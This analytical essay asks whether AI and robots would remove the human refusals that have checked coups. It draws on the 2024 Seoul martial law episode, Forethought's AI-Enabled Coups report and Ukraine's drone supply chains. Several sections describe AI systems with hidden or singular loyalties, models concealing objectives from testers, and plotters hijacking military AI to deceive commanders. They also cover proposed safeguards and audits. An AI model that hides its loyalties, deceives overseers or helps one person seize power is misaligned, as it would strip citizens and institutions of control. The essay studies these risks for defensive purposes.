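Both countries have also seen the opposite outcome. In February 1979 the Shah of Iran's army, much of it conscripts, declared itself neutral after months of protest, and his monarchy collapsed within hours. The new rulers created the Revolutionary Guards that spring, partly because they didn't trust the army they had inherited. In May 1980, South Korean soldiers killed more than 160 civilians in the city of Gwangju, by the official count. The soldiers included paratroopers from the Special Warfare Command, which Yoon also called on. Officers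 in 2024 would have known that the general behind the crackdown ruled the country for most of the 1980s, and that the courts convicted him of insurrection in the 1990s, under a democratic government.

The makeup of the force and what its members expect to happen to them afterwards matter more here than national character, which explains very little.

### The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments, economies and cultures serve people tolerably well mainly because they need people to run them. They claim that AI could remove this need piece by piece, without any sudden seizure of power, including governments' need for people in the police, intelligence services and military.

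They describe two ways in which a human force ties a government to its people. First, the government can't do too much harm to the part of the population it recruits from, because the force might overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Second, members of the force can refuse particular orders, individually or as whole organisations. AI would weaken both ties by automating the force. It would also make protest harder, because a state with good enough surveillance could predict unrest and shut it down before it built up any pressure.

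Seoul is a good example of the second tie. The first is harder to see there, since the 707th consists of career soldiers rather than a cross-section of the public, and nobody in uniform threatened to overthrow Yoon. A ruler can loosen the first tie without any technology by choosing what Kulveit and colleagues call the "portion of the population" from which a force is drawn. Iran conscripts its young men, but against protesters it relies heavily on forces whose members it selects for loyalty, so the tie protects the families of the loyal and few others.

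This is a problem for the dominance argument, because in Iran the check that machines are supposed to remove was already largely gone. A ruler in that position would still gain something from machines, since he must pay his guards, give them business privileges and worry that they will replace him. But his citizens would lose less than South Koreans would. Machines pose the greatest threat to people whose army would refuse to shoot them, and most of those people live in democracies.

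### An obedient machine in Seoul

If Yoon had commanded machines that did whatever he told them, they would not have opened the gates for half an hour or let lawmakers climb the walls. They could have flown to the Assembly without waiting for a colonel to ask why. He would quite plausibly have prevented the vote that night, since keeping out forty of the lawmakers who voted would have been enough.

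Whether machines could have replaced the soldiers depends on the machine. The small attack drones used in Ukraine can blow people up but can't carry them out of a building. With only those, Yoon could have threatened or killed the lawmakers, but he had ordered neither. Soldiers can push, block and grab people or stand in a doorway looking dangerous, and a self-coup mostly requires this kind of force. Robots that could do this to a crowd without killing anyone would be harder to build than drones that kill, but a ruler would need them unless he was prepared to kill everyone in the chamber.

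Software would have helped sooner with the arrests. The counterintelligence commander had to ask Hong for the whereabouts of 14 people, which gave Hong a chance to refuse. A system with access to phone locations and street cameras could have located them in seconds. Such a system needs no weapons, and much of the technology already exists.

Yoon's incompetence also contributed to the failure, but machines might have made him a better planner. He kept the plan from most of his own government because many of those he told might have objected or leaked it. That secrecy is one reason the helicopters lacked clearance and the troops arrived late. Someone who needs fewer accomplices can prepare more thoroughly, so automation would have removed some of the bad planning as well as the reluctant soldiers.

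A court found that Yoon had ordered drone flights into North Korea in 2024 to raise tensions and create a pretext for martial law, and sentenced him to 30 years in prison. An appeals court cut this to 23 in December 2026, according to Report's *Срок тюремного заключения экс-президента Южной Кореи сокращен до 23 лет* (2026). His lawyers say the flights were a response to the balloons full of rubbish that North Korea had been sending south. Unlike the operation at the Assembly, the flights went ahead, probably more because of the target than because of the drones, since sending aircraft over an enemy state looks like ordinary military work. But they show a weakness in relying on people to refuse orders, and machines would make it worse. People can refuse an order only if they can tell what it is for, and fewer of them can tell when a leader divides a plan into many small technical tasks.

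If Yoon had sent machines to the Assembly instead of soldiers, he would still have faced a hostile majority, a divided party, protests, a falling stock market and allies he had taken by surprise. The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon’s 7-year jail sentence* or the Carnegie Endowment describes each of these problems. Civil servants and judges would have had to decide whether to treat his decrees as law. This is Arendt's distinction between violence and power, which matters a good deal in the weeks after a coup but less if the ruler can hold on for years.

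Yoon's arrest also depended on his guards' cooperation. When investigators came to arrest him on 3 January 2025, his security service turned them away with vehicles and a human chain. They came back on 15 January with far more police, and most of the guards stood aside. If machines under Yoon's command had guarded the house, the police would have had to fight their way in, and there might have been no trial.

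All of this assumes that the machines would follow the president's orders. Colonel Kim held up the helicopters for 40 minutes because they had no clearance, and a computer that enforced the airspace rules would also have held them up, perhaps for longer. So automation could have helped Yoon or stopped him, depending on whose instructions the designers built it to follow.

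## The AI-enabled coup: Forethought's scenario and its critics

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has examined the case where an army's machines follow one person. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize a state, even an established democracy. This is the most developed form of the dominance argument. Arendt and Amodei mostly describe someone who already commands obedient machines, whereas Davidson and colleagues ask how someone would gain that command and who could prevent it.

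### The assumed capabilities

Forethought's scenario assumes AI far more capable than anything that existed when it was written. These systems would outperform the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion, hacking and public administration, and robots could fully replace soldiers and manual workers. Forethought acknowledges that experts disagree about whether and when this will happen, but notes that many researchers and company leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years.

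Much of the argument depends on quantity. The research group Epoch estimates that the largest AI company will have enough chips by 2030 for about $10^{23}$ calculations a second. Estimates for the human brain run from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$. If an AI system needs as much computation as a brain to do the same work, the number of copies the company can run lies between

$$\frac{10^{23}}{10^{17}} = 10^{6} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{10^{23}}{10^{13}} = 10^{10}$$

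or between one million and ten billion. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American works about 1,800, so the copies would equal roughly 5 million to 50 billion human workers.

This range is too wide to be much use. About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide. At the low end, one company's AI would do a quarter as much work as they do, and at the high end 2,500 times as much. Davidson and colleagues think the high end is more likely, because recent progress suggests that AI needs less computation than the larger estimates for the brain imply, and because AI that can do research should find ways to run itself with less computation. Both figures depend on AI being able to match a brain's efficiency.

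For physical work they cite a rough estimate by Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour, including its purchase price spread over its working life. Todd thinks this could fall below $1 once factories mass-produce them. Keeping 1,000 robots on guard around the clock would cost a ruler about $158 million a year at $18 an hour, but less than $9 million at $1. That drop would sharply lower the cost of repression in Aidt and Jensen's inequality. But the price matters only if the robots can do a guard's job, and Davidson and colleagues say that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

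### Loyalty and access

Forethought uses the term "singular loyalty" for AI systems built to obey one person or a small group above the law or any institution. In its example, nobody needs to be planning a coup. Tension with a foreign rival is rising, and military officials are buying robot soldiers in a hurry. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he should have robots that obey him. The designers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first. Some of the robots will then carry out an illegal order.

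In episode 46 of AXRP (2025), Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk, Davidson points out that a president could present all this as normal practice. Drones have never checked whether an order is legal, because their human operators were responsible for that. Designers who want robots to check legality would also face a difficult problem, because they would have to decide in advance what a robot should do when the president and the courts disagree about the law.

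AI can also have a hidden loyalty, meaning that it seems to serve the army or the government but really works for somebody else. Davidson and colleagues think the head of a leading AI company is most likely to benefit, because he controls the people and machines that build the AI. They grant that in 2025 AI could deceive its users only in basic ways that were easy to discover, and that secretly building a hidden loyalty into a major product would have been very difficult. They expect this to become easier if AI does most of the development work and few humans are watching. Detection methods should improve too, and they don't claim to know whether detection or concealment will improve faster.

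The last danger is exclusive access, where a few people have much better AI than everyone else and use it for strategy, propaganda, weapons design or hacking. The cost of building the most advanced models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, which pushes out smaller developers. AI that does AI research could also turn a short lead into a huge one. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone brings three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI research is fully automated. A rival four months behind would then be like someone competing against ChatGPT with GPT-2, an early language model that wrote rambling text.

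Their footnotes also contain evidence against this. In one dataset of the most expensive models, four groups account for every model from 2000 to 2020, but more than twenty groups appear after that. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability also falls about threefold each year, so poorer developers can often copy the leaders a year or two later. This helps competition in general but is less helpful against a coup, because plotters who need a decisive advantage for only a week can act before others catch up.

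### Presidents, officers and company heads

A head of state has the easiest route to a coup because he can carry out most of it openly. In the scenario Davidson describes on the AXRP podcast, a president first gets the military's machines to obey him, then starts to ignore the courts and the legislature. When protesters fill the streets, he orders the machines to disperse them. He would probably avoid killing many people, since he still wants to look legitimate. As it becomes obvious that nothing can stop him, he replaces uncooperative officials with AI. Davidson compares this to Venezuela, where leaders dismantled a healthy democracy over many years but had to keep human supporters on their side throughout.

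Officers could attempt a coup before robot soldiers exist. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, most of the military relies on the same AI system for strategic advice. A few officers with access to the most advanced hacking tools break into it and use it to tell every commander at the same moment that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Nobody resists, because each commander thinks the others have accepted the coup.

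The head of an AI company has the best AI from the start but no legal authority over any army. He could put a hidden loyalty into systems that the military later adopts, or build his own weapons in automated factories before the government notices. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has tried to seize power with its own products. He thinks this is because soldiers had to operate the weapons and governments bought from several firms. The closest case that came up in the interview was Yevgeny Prigozhin, who owned a mercenary company rather than a factory and whose men marched towards Moscow in 2023 before turning back. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a company that designed the whole army's systems would have no rival suppliers.

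Davidson also lists reasons why this would be hard. The loyalty would have to stay hidden for years, since someone could invent a better test and run it on an old copy. Armies use hundreds of specialised systems made by different contractors, and a company would have to control enough of them. Military engineers already look for foreign tampering and might find the company's by accident. These obstacles make the company route much less likely than the presidential one. A president's request for obedient robots may be legal, and many of his voters will find it reasonable, but a company head has to commit to a conspiracy years before it can succeed.

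Filan suggested another reason for a company head to hesitate. An AI that he built to hide its loyalty from everyone else might also be hiding something from him. Even if he were 95% sure of its loyalty, he would be taking a one in 20 chance of handing the country to a machine, when he already has a comfortable life. Davidson was not convinced, because the company would have better tests than outsiders, and teaching an AI to fool outsiders does not make it want to fool its makers. But he accepted that a plotter would need to push his AI into the military faster than his competitors, so anyone who worried about losing control of it would have a reason to hold back.

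When asked, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, but called the number "very made up". He reached it by assuming that two doubtful steps each had a probability of about 40%, though these multiply to 16%, and then wondered whether to add the risks from presidents and companies together. The figure is useful mainly as a sign of how seriously he takes the danger. He thinks the risk is higher in China and Russia, where the leader has already removed most of the obstacles.

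### How few soldiers a coup needs

A plotter wouldn't have to control the whole military. Davidson and colleagues cite the 1967 coup in Dahomey, now Benin, where 60 troops deposed the president, and the 1981 coup in Ghana, which took ten soldiers. They also cite a coup in Gabon in which 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba, which they date to 1963 and count as a success. That coup took place in February 1964, and French troops restored M'Ba within about two days.

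A small group of soldiers can't defeat an army, so when their coup succeeds, the rest of the army must have let them win. Davidson takes his explanation from *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Most soldiers want to avoid fighting their own side, and if there is a fight, they want to be with the winners. The plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won. They capture a radio station and a few important buildings, announce that the generals support them, and wait. Each unit hears no objection and concludes that the others have gone along with the coup. In some coups, the plotters call the senior officers to a meeting, tell them that everyone present has agreed, and see whether anyone objects. A tenth of the army can win this way even if most of the rest would have preferred the old government.

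Davidson told AXRP that 10% of the machines might also be enough, provided that the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Human soldiers stay in their barracks because of what they believe about one another, and a rumour or a brave general can change their minds. Robot soldiers would stay put because their designers had decided, years earlier, that they should do so when it is unclear who is in charge. Under that rule, a plotter may need very few machines, but if the rest are built to defend parliament, he needs enough to beat them. Armies may well choose the passive rule, since robots that intervene in politics on their own judgement sound more dangerous.

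### What a supply cut can do in a week

The speed of coups is a serious problem for the dependence argument. Yoon had about two and a half hours before parliament voted. A ruler with a million small attack drones could use 60,000 a day, the highest estimate for Ukraine's entire war, for more than two weeks without a delivery. Controlling a capital would take far fewer. At 1,000 a day, the stock would last almost three years, though many of the batteries might fail sooner. If a foreign factory stopped sending motors the morning after the coup, the ruler would not notice for months.

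A supplier can prevent a coup if it acts early enough. It could refuse to sell weapons that obey one person, or refuse to sell any to a government that looks likely to misuse them. It could also keep control of something the weapons constantly need, such as software in its own data centre. Once the government has large stockpiles and the software runs on the weapons themselves, suppliers can only weaken the regime that follows a coup.

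This might still deter a general who expects his machines to break down within two years. But he would have to believe that suppliers will refuse him for all that time, and foreign governments and companies often make deals with whoever is in power. He can also buy spare parts in advance, and if he is ambitious, he may assume he will find a solution later.

Davidson mentions a different coup in Ghana, in which soldiers took power without much trouble but couldn't run the country. So many parts of society were unhappy with their rule that the soldiers gave power back to a more democratic government. Ghana also shows how long a regime can last when society's resistance is weaker. Jerry Rawlings, who led the coup of 1981, didn't hold a presidential election until 1992 and stayed in office until 2001.

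### Replacing the strikers

Davidson and colleagues reply that AI could also automate the labour a regime depends on. The new ruler could replace striking workers with AI and robots, and eventually replace the allies who helped him take power. More broadly, Davidson told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that countries have needed healthy, capable citizens to compete and that AI would end that need. He added that military coups have been common wherever people could get away with them and that democracy has been the exception in history, so he did not regard a seizure of power by a few people as science fiction.

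If the reply is right, it defeats most of the dependence argument, because a ruler whose robots can mine metal, make motors and repair other robots no longer depends on foreign suppliers or mechanics. However, this would take much more automation than an army would. A few thousand armed machines might hold a capital city, but running a country takes millions of workers in thousands of different jobs, and the ruler would need machines ready to replace them in the week a strike began.

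Suppose a country has 30 million workers and the ruler has a million robots that can do any of their jobs. Because each robot works nearly five times as many hours as a person, the robots could do the work of almost 5 million people, or about a sixth of the workforce. Losing the rest of that work would be a disaster for the economy, but the robots might still keep the power stations, ports and weapons factories open, which could be enough for a ruler who doesn't mind governing a poor country.

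The order in which the technologies arrive therefore matters. If machines can fight before they can do most other work, there will be a period when a robot army could install a dictator but a general strike could still bring him down. Davidson and colleagues think all these capabilities might appear at around the same time, because AI that automates research would speed up everything at once. This possibility is one of the report's most important points for anyone who hopes strikes will remain effective.

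A company secretly building up arms would need automated labour even before the coup, so that it could design and make weapons without human workers who might report it. It would also need electricity, metal and chips, which it would probably buy from outside suppliers.

### Tests and rivals

Armies test weapons before they use them, which ought to reduce the risk from hidden loyalties. Davidson told AXRP that "the military isn't stupid" and might well make such a plot fail. Some experimental evidence suggests that testers can succeed if they get enough access. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. According to Davidson and colleagues, teams that could study the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. An army's chances of finding a hidden loyalty therefore depend partly on what its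 supplier lets it see. Tests at purchase may also come too late if someone has already compromised the AI that designed the weapon, and in a war, generals may skip some tests.

Testing does very little to prevent singular loyalty, because the army wants obedient robots and a robot that obeys the president in every trial will pass. Filan noticed a similar problem with research on alignment, the effort to make AI do what people want. Better alignment helps against AI that pursues its own goals, but a president who wants a loyal army needs it too. Davidson answered that a president could stage a coup with machines he wrongly believed to be loyal, and would later lose power to them.

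Filan also asked why other people wouldn't use their own AI to stop a coup. In the presidential case, Davidson answers convincingly that the government controls the robots. The president's opponents may have equally good AI for legal arguments and political strategy, but they can't install it in the army's machines. A company head is more exposed to rivals, because he needs AI much better than anybody else's until he has built weapons or got them into service. More than twenty organisations are training expensive models, so he can't count on keeping that lead.

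### The proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies and governments to agree on rules now, before the technology can help anyone stage a coup. They think it is especially practical and important to put such rules in model specs, which are documents describing how an AI system should behave, and in government contracts for AI. Among other measures, they recommend that armies buy AI from several independent providers and make sure no single person directs enough of it to seize power. The table matches their proposals to the routes they are meant to block. The last column is an inference about whose refusal would start to matter.

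| Route to power | Proposed safeguard | Who could then refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Military machines obey one leader | Orders go through several officials, possibly with a judge's veto | Senior officers and judges |
| Military machines have a hidden loyalty | Several independent AI providers, and outside audits | Competing companies and auditors |
| A plotter hacks military machines | Defenders use the best cyber tools first, while several people monitor them | Security staff |
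| A company or official builds weapons in secret | Government oversight of AI weapons research | Legislators and inspectors |
| A leader uses superior AI to outmanoeuvre opponents | Wide access to strategic AI, and a ban on partisan use by government | Opposition parties and civil servants |

They also want AI systems to follow the law and refuse to take part in a coup.

Using several providers could solve the problem of speed. Davidson suggested to AXRP that one company's AI could control a robot while a second company's AI had the ability to shut it down. A plotter would then have to corrupt both, and the second company could stop the robot in seconds, whereas a supplier of motors would need months. Generals will probably dislike this idea, since an enemy who captured the shutdown system could disarm them during a war. The company that ran the shutdown system would also hold part of the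 country's armed force. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that having several contractors gives no protection if they all use the same company's AI to design their products.

The rule about a single person requires somebody to say how much military AI is enough for a coup, a difficulty they don't resolve. Their own examples suggest that the amount could be very small. Ten soldiers were enough in Ghana because the others did not intervene. Limiting each commander to a tenth of the machines won't help if the other nine-tenths are built not to intervene. The limit works only if the rest of the force would resist, so the rule about inaction has to be settled first.

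Requiring several people to approve an order is more promising, but it restores only a little of the check that automation removes. If every large deployment needed three signatures, a coup would take three conspirators instead of one. In a human battalion, several hundred people can hang back, including those who would have to carry out the assault. The three signatories would be senior officials, probably miles away, and the president might have appointed all of them. Giving a judge a veto would help, because the president would find it harder to choose the judge.

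A determined leader could also try to remove the safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service alone, and that legislators and companies would resist losing their share of control. This may be optimistic, since Davidson also told AXRP that companies could be in a weak position if the executive demanded AI without restrictions. Their better reply is that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would never plot a coup from scratch but might attempt one if they already commanded an obedient army. Safeguards that would take a year's effort to break may still stop such a person by removing the easy opportunity.

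Some safeguards also conflict with other aims. A US congressional commission has called for a national AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project. Putting the best AI in one place might keep it away from terrorists and foreign spies, but it would give whoever ran the project exclusive access. Davidson thinks a very carefully designed central project could be safer than the present situation, in which company heads face few checks. He still prefers several regulated companies, partly because their systems could inspect one another.

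### Cyber capability in 2026

In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought that nobody could yet stage a coup by hacking military machines, because armies had too few autonomous systems for an attacker to take over. They also thought the attacker would need much better hacking AI than the defenders had. AI has since moved a good deal closer to meeting that second condition. In 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release, because it could find and exploit software weaknesses by itself. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that the model could also carry out multi-stage attacks.

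Anthropic limited the model to its own staff, a small number of customers and the members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies that includes Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase. The members use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get similar tools. Davidson and colleagues had recommended a similar approach for critical systems. However responsible the company's motives, this is also exclusive access. Anthropic chose which organisations could defend themselves first, and no law or public body governed that choice.

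The main effect on coups is that a plot may need fewer people. Attacks on communications or electricity used to take a team of skilled hackers, any of whom could refuse or reveal the plot. If AI does most of their work, a handful of plotters could cause confusion while soldiers and politicians are trying to find out who is in charge. Under Singh's theory, this is when a coup succeeds or fails, so even a few hours of silence from the government could affect the outcome.

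However, hacking alone could give the plotters an army only if there were enough military machines that could act without people and that an attacker could reach through a network. Until then, plotters who shut down a capital's telephones would still need soldiers willing to occupy its parliament.

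## Ukraine's drones: parts, factories and operators

Russia's war in Ukraine has used up more drones than any earlier war, and both armies buy many of the parts for their drones from China. This makes it the best available test of the objection from supply. If a foreign supplier can have power over an army that fights with machines, the Chinese government should have that power here. China has tightened its export controls several times since 2023, yet Ukraine's drone output has kept growing. But China has never stopped selling parts entirely, so the war doesn't show what an embargo would do.

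### Output, cost and casualties

Ukraine made 3,000 to 5,000 drones in 2022, according to *Building the Arsenal*, a 2025 study by the Kyiv research group Snake Island Institute and Ukraine's arms makers' association. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said the country was making 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*).

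Other figures for 2026 are hard to reconcile with Zelensky's. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian Defense Companies Moving To All Domestic Production Of Components* reports that in March an official at Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology group, gave the year's plan as just over 7 million drones. In UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026), Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, put the number of FPV drones alone at 8 to 9 million. He said factories make even more bombers and interceptors than FPV drones, which would bring the total above 16 million. Zelensky's figure probably deserves more weight than a soldier's estimate, although a wartime president has reasons to round up.

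The defence ministry's purchases at least confirm that drone production is rising. Powers (2026) reports in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* that the ministry's procurement agency ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. The headline is wrong because 3.7 times as many is a rise of 270%, and because one agency's deliveries aren't the country's production.

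Ten million drones a year is about 27,000 a day. Smith's figure of 60,000 FPV drones a day still looks too high, since it would require 22 million a year, and 25,000 a day is a generous round estimate. Each drone costs several hundred dollars, according to *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a study for the British defence institute RUSI. In its 2026 budget, the US Army requests sets of six small drones, with a controller and goggles, at $34,846 a set, or about $5,800 per drone.

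The army loses every FPV drone it launches, even those that hit nothing. Tollast puts the typical success rate at 30%, though this depends heavily on the weather and the pilot's training.

Robert Brovdi, who leads Ukraine's drone forces, says drones cause more than 90% of Russian battlefield losses, according to the Kyiv Post. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, says they take part in more than 90% of confirmed strikes, which is a different measure. Both men built their careers on drones. A count of confirmed strikes also probably leaves out a lot of artillery, because drones carry cameras and shells don't, and Ukrainian units earn points towards new equipment by uploading video of their hits. RUSI researchers estimated in early 2025 that drones accounted for 60 to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment, which would still make them the most important weapon in the war.

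If 25,000 FPV drones flew every day and 30% succeeded, they would hit 7,500 targets a day, while Ukraine claims to kill or wound roughly 1,000 Russian soldiers a day. Some hits will be on vehicles, buildings and men already wounded, but a gap this large suggests that many drones never fly or that fewer than 30% succeed. On these figures, Ukraine builds about 25 FPV drones for each Russian casualty, which would cost $12,500 at $500 per drone.

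### The parts of a small attack drone

An FPV drone is simple enough to assemble in a rented workshop. Four electric motors turn the propellers, a small computer keeps the aircraft level, and a camera and radio let the pilot see and steer. Ukrainian firms now do almost all the assembly. The table, based on the Snake Island Institute's study, shows what they still have to import.

| Part | Work in Ukraine | Imports |
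|---|---|---|
| Frame | Workshops cut and mould most frames | Carbon fibre |
| Motors | Factories wind and assemble them | Magnets, copper wire and winding machines |
| Flight controller, which keeps the drone level | Firms design boards, solder them and load the software | Chips from Europe, Japan and China |
| Speed controllers, which drive the motors | Some firms assemble them | Power transistors, mostly from China and Taiwan |
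| Battery | Firms build packs | Cells from China, South Korea and Taiwan |
| Thermal camera | Firms design and assemble it | Sensors and lenses, mostly from China |

Magnets are the hardest drone part to replace. Drone motors need neodymium magnets because cheaper kinds are too weak for their weight. China refines 98% of the world's rare earths, the metals used in these magnets, and makes more than 80% of the magnets themselves. Ukraine's own rare earth deposits are on land that Russia occupies. When the Ukrainian company Vyriy tried in 2024 to build a drone entirely from local parts, it still had to buy Chinese magnets and some electronics.

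In 2025, Ukraine's largest motor maker, Motor-G, was producing nearly 100,000 motors a month, enough for nearly 25,000 drones at four motors each. The government wanted 400,000 drones a month. Local production has probably grown much since then. According to Defense Daily, Azhnyuk, the drone software maker whom Smith interviewed, told reporters in March 2026 that Ukraine made 80 to 90% of drones' "first-level" components, including motors. But a Ukrainian motor with Chinese magnets counts as Ukrainian on this measure, so the percentage can rise while China can still stop production.

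Thermal cameras have the same problem. In AP's *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal* (October 2026), an executive at the camera maker Odd Systems says of the remaining Chinese components, "Without this 5%, there is no camera." Some very cheap parts are just as hard to avoid. A Chinese chip called the AT7456E overlays speed and battery level on the pilot's video, and no Western or Japanese firm makes a direct equivalent. Engineers could use a more powerful chip, but it would cost more and require redesigning the board. In RBC-Ukraine's *Виробники зброї назвали головний дефіцит для українського ОПК* (June 2026), manufacturers say that changing even one part often means retesting the drone and adapting its software.

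### China's export controls

In April 2022 DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the world market for small drones, imposed the first restriction by suspending direct sales to Ukraine and Russia. Volunteers bought its drones elsewhere, and the price of the Mavic 3 rose from about $2,600 to $2,900. In 2023 Ukraine reportedly bought 60% of the Mavics DJI made.

DJI also had some control through software. Its drones could reveal the operator's position to anyone with the right receiver, and the company said users couldn't switch this off. Ukrainian and Russian programmers modified the software to switch it off anyway. One account that Tollast cites counts 40 such modifications in two years. The owner's control over Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukraine's army relies on, is harder to remove because the company runs the network itself.

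The Chinese government then added its own controls. In June 2023 it restricted exports of long-range drones weighing more than 7 kg, and that September it began requiring licences for engines, infrared cameras and radio equipment. In September 2024 it restricted the ordinary parts of small drones. CSIS's *Why China’s UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine’s Negotiating Power* lists flight controllers, carbon frames, motors, radio modules and navigation cameras among them. The government began requiring licences for some rare earths and magnets in April 2025, and it tightened its controls again in summer 2026.

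Some parts tripled in price. Of the 30 Ukrainian manufacturers that the Snake Island Institute surveyed, 12 reported delays in deliveries from China. Vyriy's chief executive, Oleksii Babenko, said in 2025 that buying through third countries added only 1 or 2% to prices and that the delays did more harm. Both accounts of prices may be right, because a new rule can make a part very expensive until traders find a way around it. One executive told AP that his company buys through partners in one country and then another. Another said firms change the product descriptions on the paperwork. Kyiv has also reportedly obtained an exemption from European Union rules so that it can buy Chinese parts, according to CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine exposes how hard it is to build* (2026).

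Official trade figures overstate how far Ukraine has reduced its dependence on Chinese drone parts. They show China's share of imported drone parts falling from nearly 90% in early 2024 to about 38% in the first half of 2025 and 28% in the first eight months of 2026. But many parts that customs officers record as Polish or Czech were very likely made in China. Purchases from China can also grow while its share falls. Ukraine imported $17.6 million of drone parts in 2023 and $135 million in 2024, so 28% of the 2024 total would be more than twice 90% of the 2023 total.

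Even the totals look doubtful. Ukraine built roughly 2.2 million drones in 2024, so $135 million comes to about $60 per drone. That seems very low, given that firms imported most of their motors, battery cells and cameras that year. Customs records probably miss a large part of the trade, possibly because companies disguise what they are buying.

Oleksandr Yakovenko of the drone maker TAF told AP that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by up to 60% and cut production by a similar amount. On a fixed budget, a 60% rise in costs would cut production by only 37.5%. The rest of the drop would have to come from shortages, which more money couldn't fix quickly.

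China's controls have therefore raised Ukraine's expenses and caused delays, but they have not stopped its factories. China tightened them gradually over three years, which gave Ukrainian firms time to find other suppliers. Motor-G needed a year and a half to develop its motors before mass production began in December 2024. The same restrictions imposed all at once in 2023 would have done far more damage.

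It is less clear why Beijing has held back. Its foreign ministry says it takes a "prudent and responsible" approach to military exports. Chinese factories also want the business. When Babenko's company found sophisticated antennas on a captured Russian drone, it traced them to a Chinese supplier and asked to buy several hundred. The supplier first refused because it had developed them for Russia, then agreed on condition that the deal stay private. If Beijing wanted to use its leverage over Ukraine, it would have to police thousands of firms like this one.

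### Russian production

Experts told AP that Russia depends on China even more than Ukraine does, partly because Western sanctions close other markets to it. Frontelligence's *Shaheds, Dollars, and Beijing* counts at least 41 Chinese components in Russia's version of the Shahed, an Iranian long-range attack drone. Euromaidan Press' *Moscow boasts of domestic drone production* reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks Russia couldn't keep up its production of these drones without Chinese parts.

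Russian firms reduce this dependence by buying the factories. Yakovenko was negotiating for the entire output of a Chinese plant that made about 100,000 motors a month when Russian buyers bought the plant. Another Chinese manufacturer later called Babenko to offer him motors with almost no wait, because its large Russian customer had bought the production lines to move them to Russia and no longer needed to order. DroneXL's *China vs. Ukraine* (2026), summarising a *Financial Times* investigation, also describes Russian companies moving whole production lines out of China.

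Once a buyer has its own production line for motors, its former motor suppliers lose their leverage. China can then disrupt production only by withholding magnets, spare parts for the machines and other supplies the line uses. Buying the line requires Beijing's tolerance only once, whereas buying motors requires it every month. Catarina Buchatskiy of the Snake Island Institute told the *Financial Times* that the trade shows "how much control the Chinese actually have over the outcome of this war". That is true of both Ukraine and Russia today, but China has been giving up some of that control in Russia's case by selling it the machines.

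Most of this leverage belongs to the Chinese government, whose foreign minister reportedly told the European Union's top diplomat in 2025 that Beijing could not accept a Russian defeat. Russians and Ukrainians who might object to the war have none of it.

### How long a stock lasts

An army can keep fighting after a supplier stops delivering until its stock runs out. If it has $S$ items, uses $u$ a day and can still get $r$ a day from elsewhere, the number of days is

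$$D = \frac{S}{u - r}$$

With no other supplier, $r$ is zero and the formula becomes stock divided by daily use. Thermal sensors are a good example because AP gives figures for both demand and the alternative supply. Ukraine needs an estimated 4 million a year, or about 10,960 a day. Europe makes about 600,000 a year, or 1,640 a day. Ukraine doesn't publish its stocks, so this example assumes it has a million sensors.

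If China cut off sensors and nobody else supplied any, the stock would last 91 days (1,000,000 ÷ 10,960). If Europe sent Ukraine every sensor it made, leaving none for its own armies and industries, the stock would last 107 days (1,000,000 ÷ 9,320), just over two weeks longer.

Rationing would help much more. If commanders kept thermal cameras for night flights and halved their use, the same stock, with Europe's help, would last 261 days. After that, Ukraine would still have 1,640 new sensors a day, 15% of what it now needs. Its army would be much weaker at night but could still fly some drones.

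A stock of parts only has to last until somebody finds or builds a replacement. A 91-day stock of motors would have run out about 15 months before the end of Motor-G's year and a half. CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War* says that even modest export controls on battery materials could disrupt drone assembly within weeks, which suggests that manufacturers keep little in reserve.

Armies outside the war have far smaller stocks of these drones. The British Army received 3,000 FPV drones in August 2025, and the US military ordered 10,000 that year. Tollast wrote that these purchases would last several days at Ukrainian rates of loss. But at 25,000 a day, the British drones would last less than three hours, and both purchases together would last about half a day.

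The effect of a supplier's refusal depends as much on the enemy as on the supplier. A million finished drones would last Ukraine 40 days at that rate, because the Russian army jams them, shoots them down and keeps sending more soldiers. They would last the ruler in the earlier coup example, who uses 1,000 a day, almost three years. A refusal can therefore cripple an army in a major war but have little effect on a government suppressing unarmed people.

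### The people behind a strike

A reconnaissance crew usually finds the target first. Its pilot watches the ground through a small drone's camera, and officers at a command post watch the feed and decide what to attack. Someone else has already driven an FPV team, its batteries and its ammunition close to the front. The team fits the explosive, launches the drone and flies it to the target. Technicians repair the drones that come back and adjust radios to avoid new jamming. The Ukrainian military has approved mobile workshops for this work, according to UA.News' *In 2026, DOT contracted for 300% more drones than last year* (2026).

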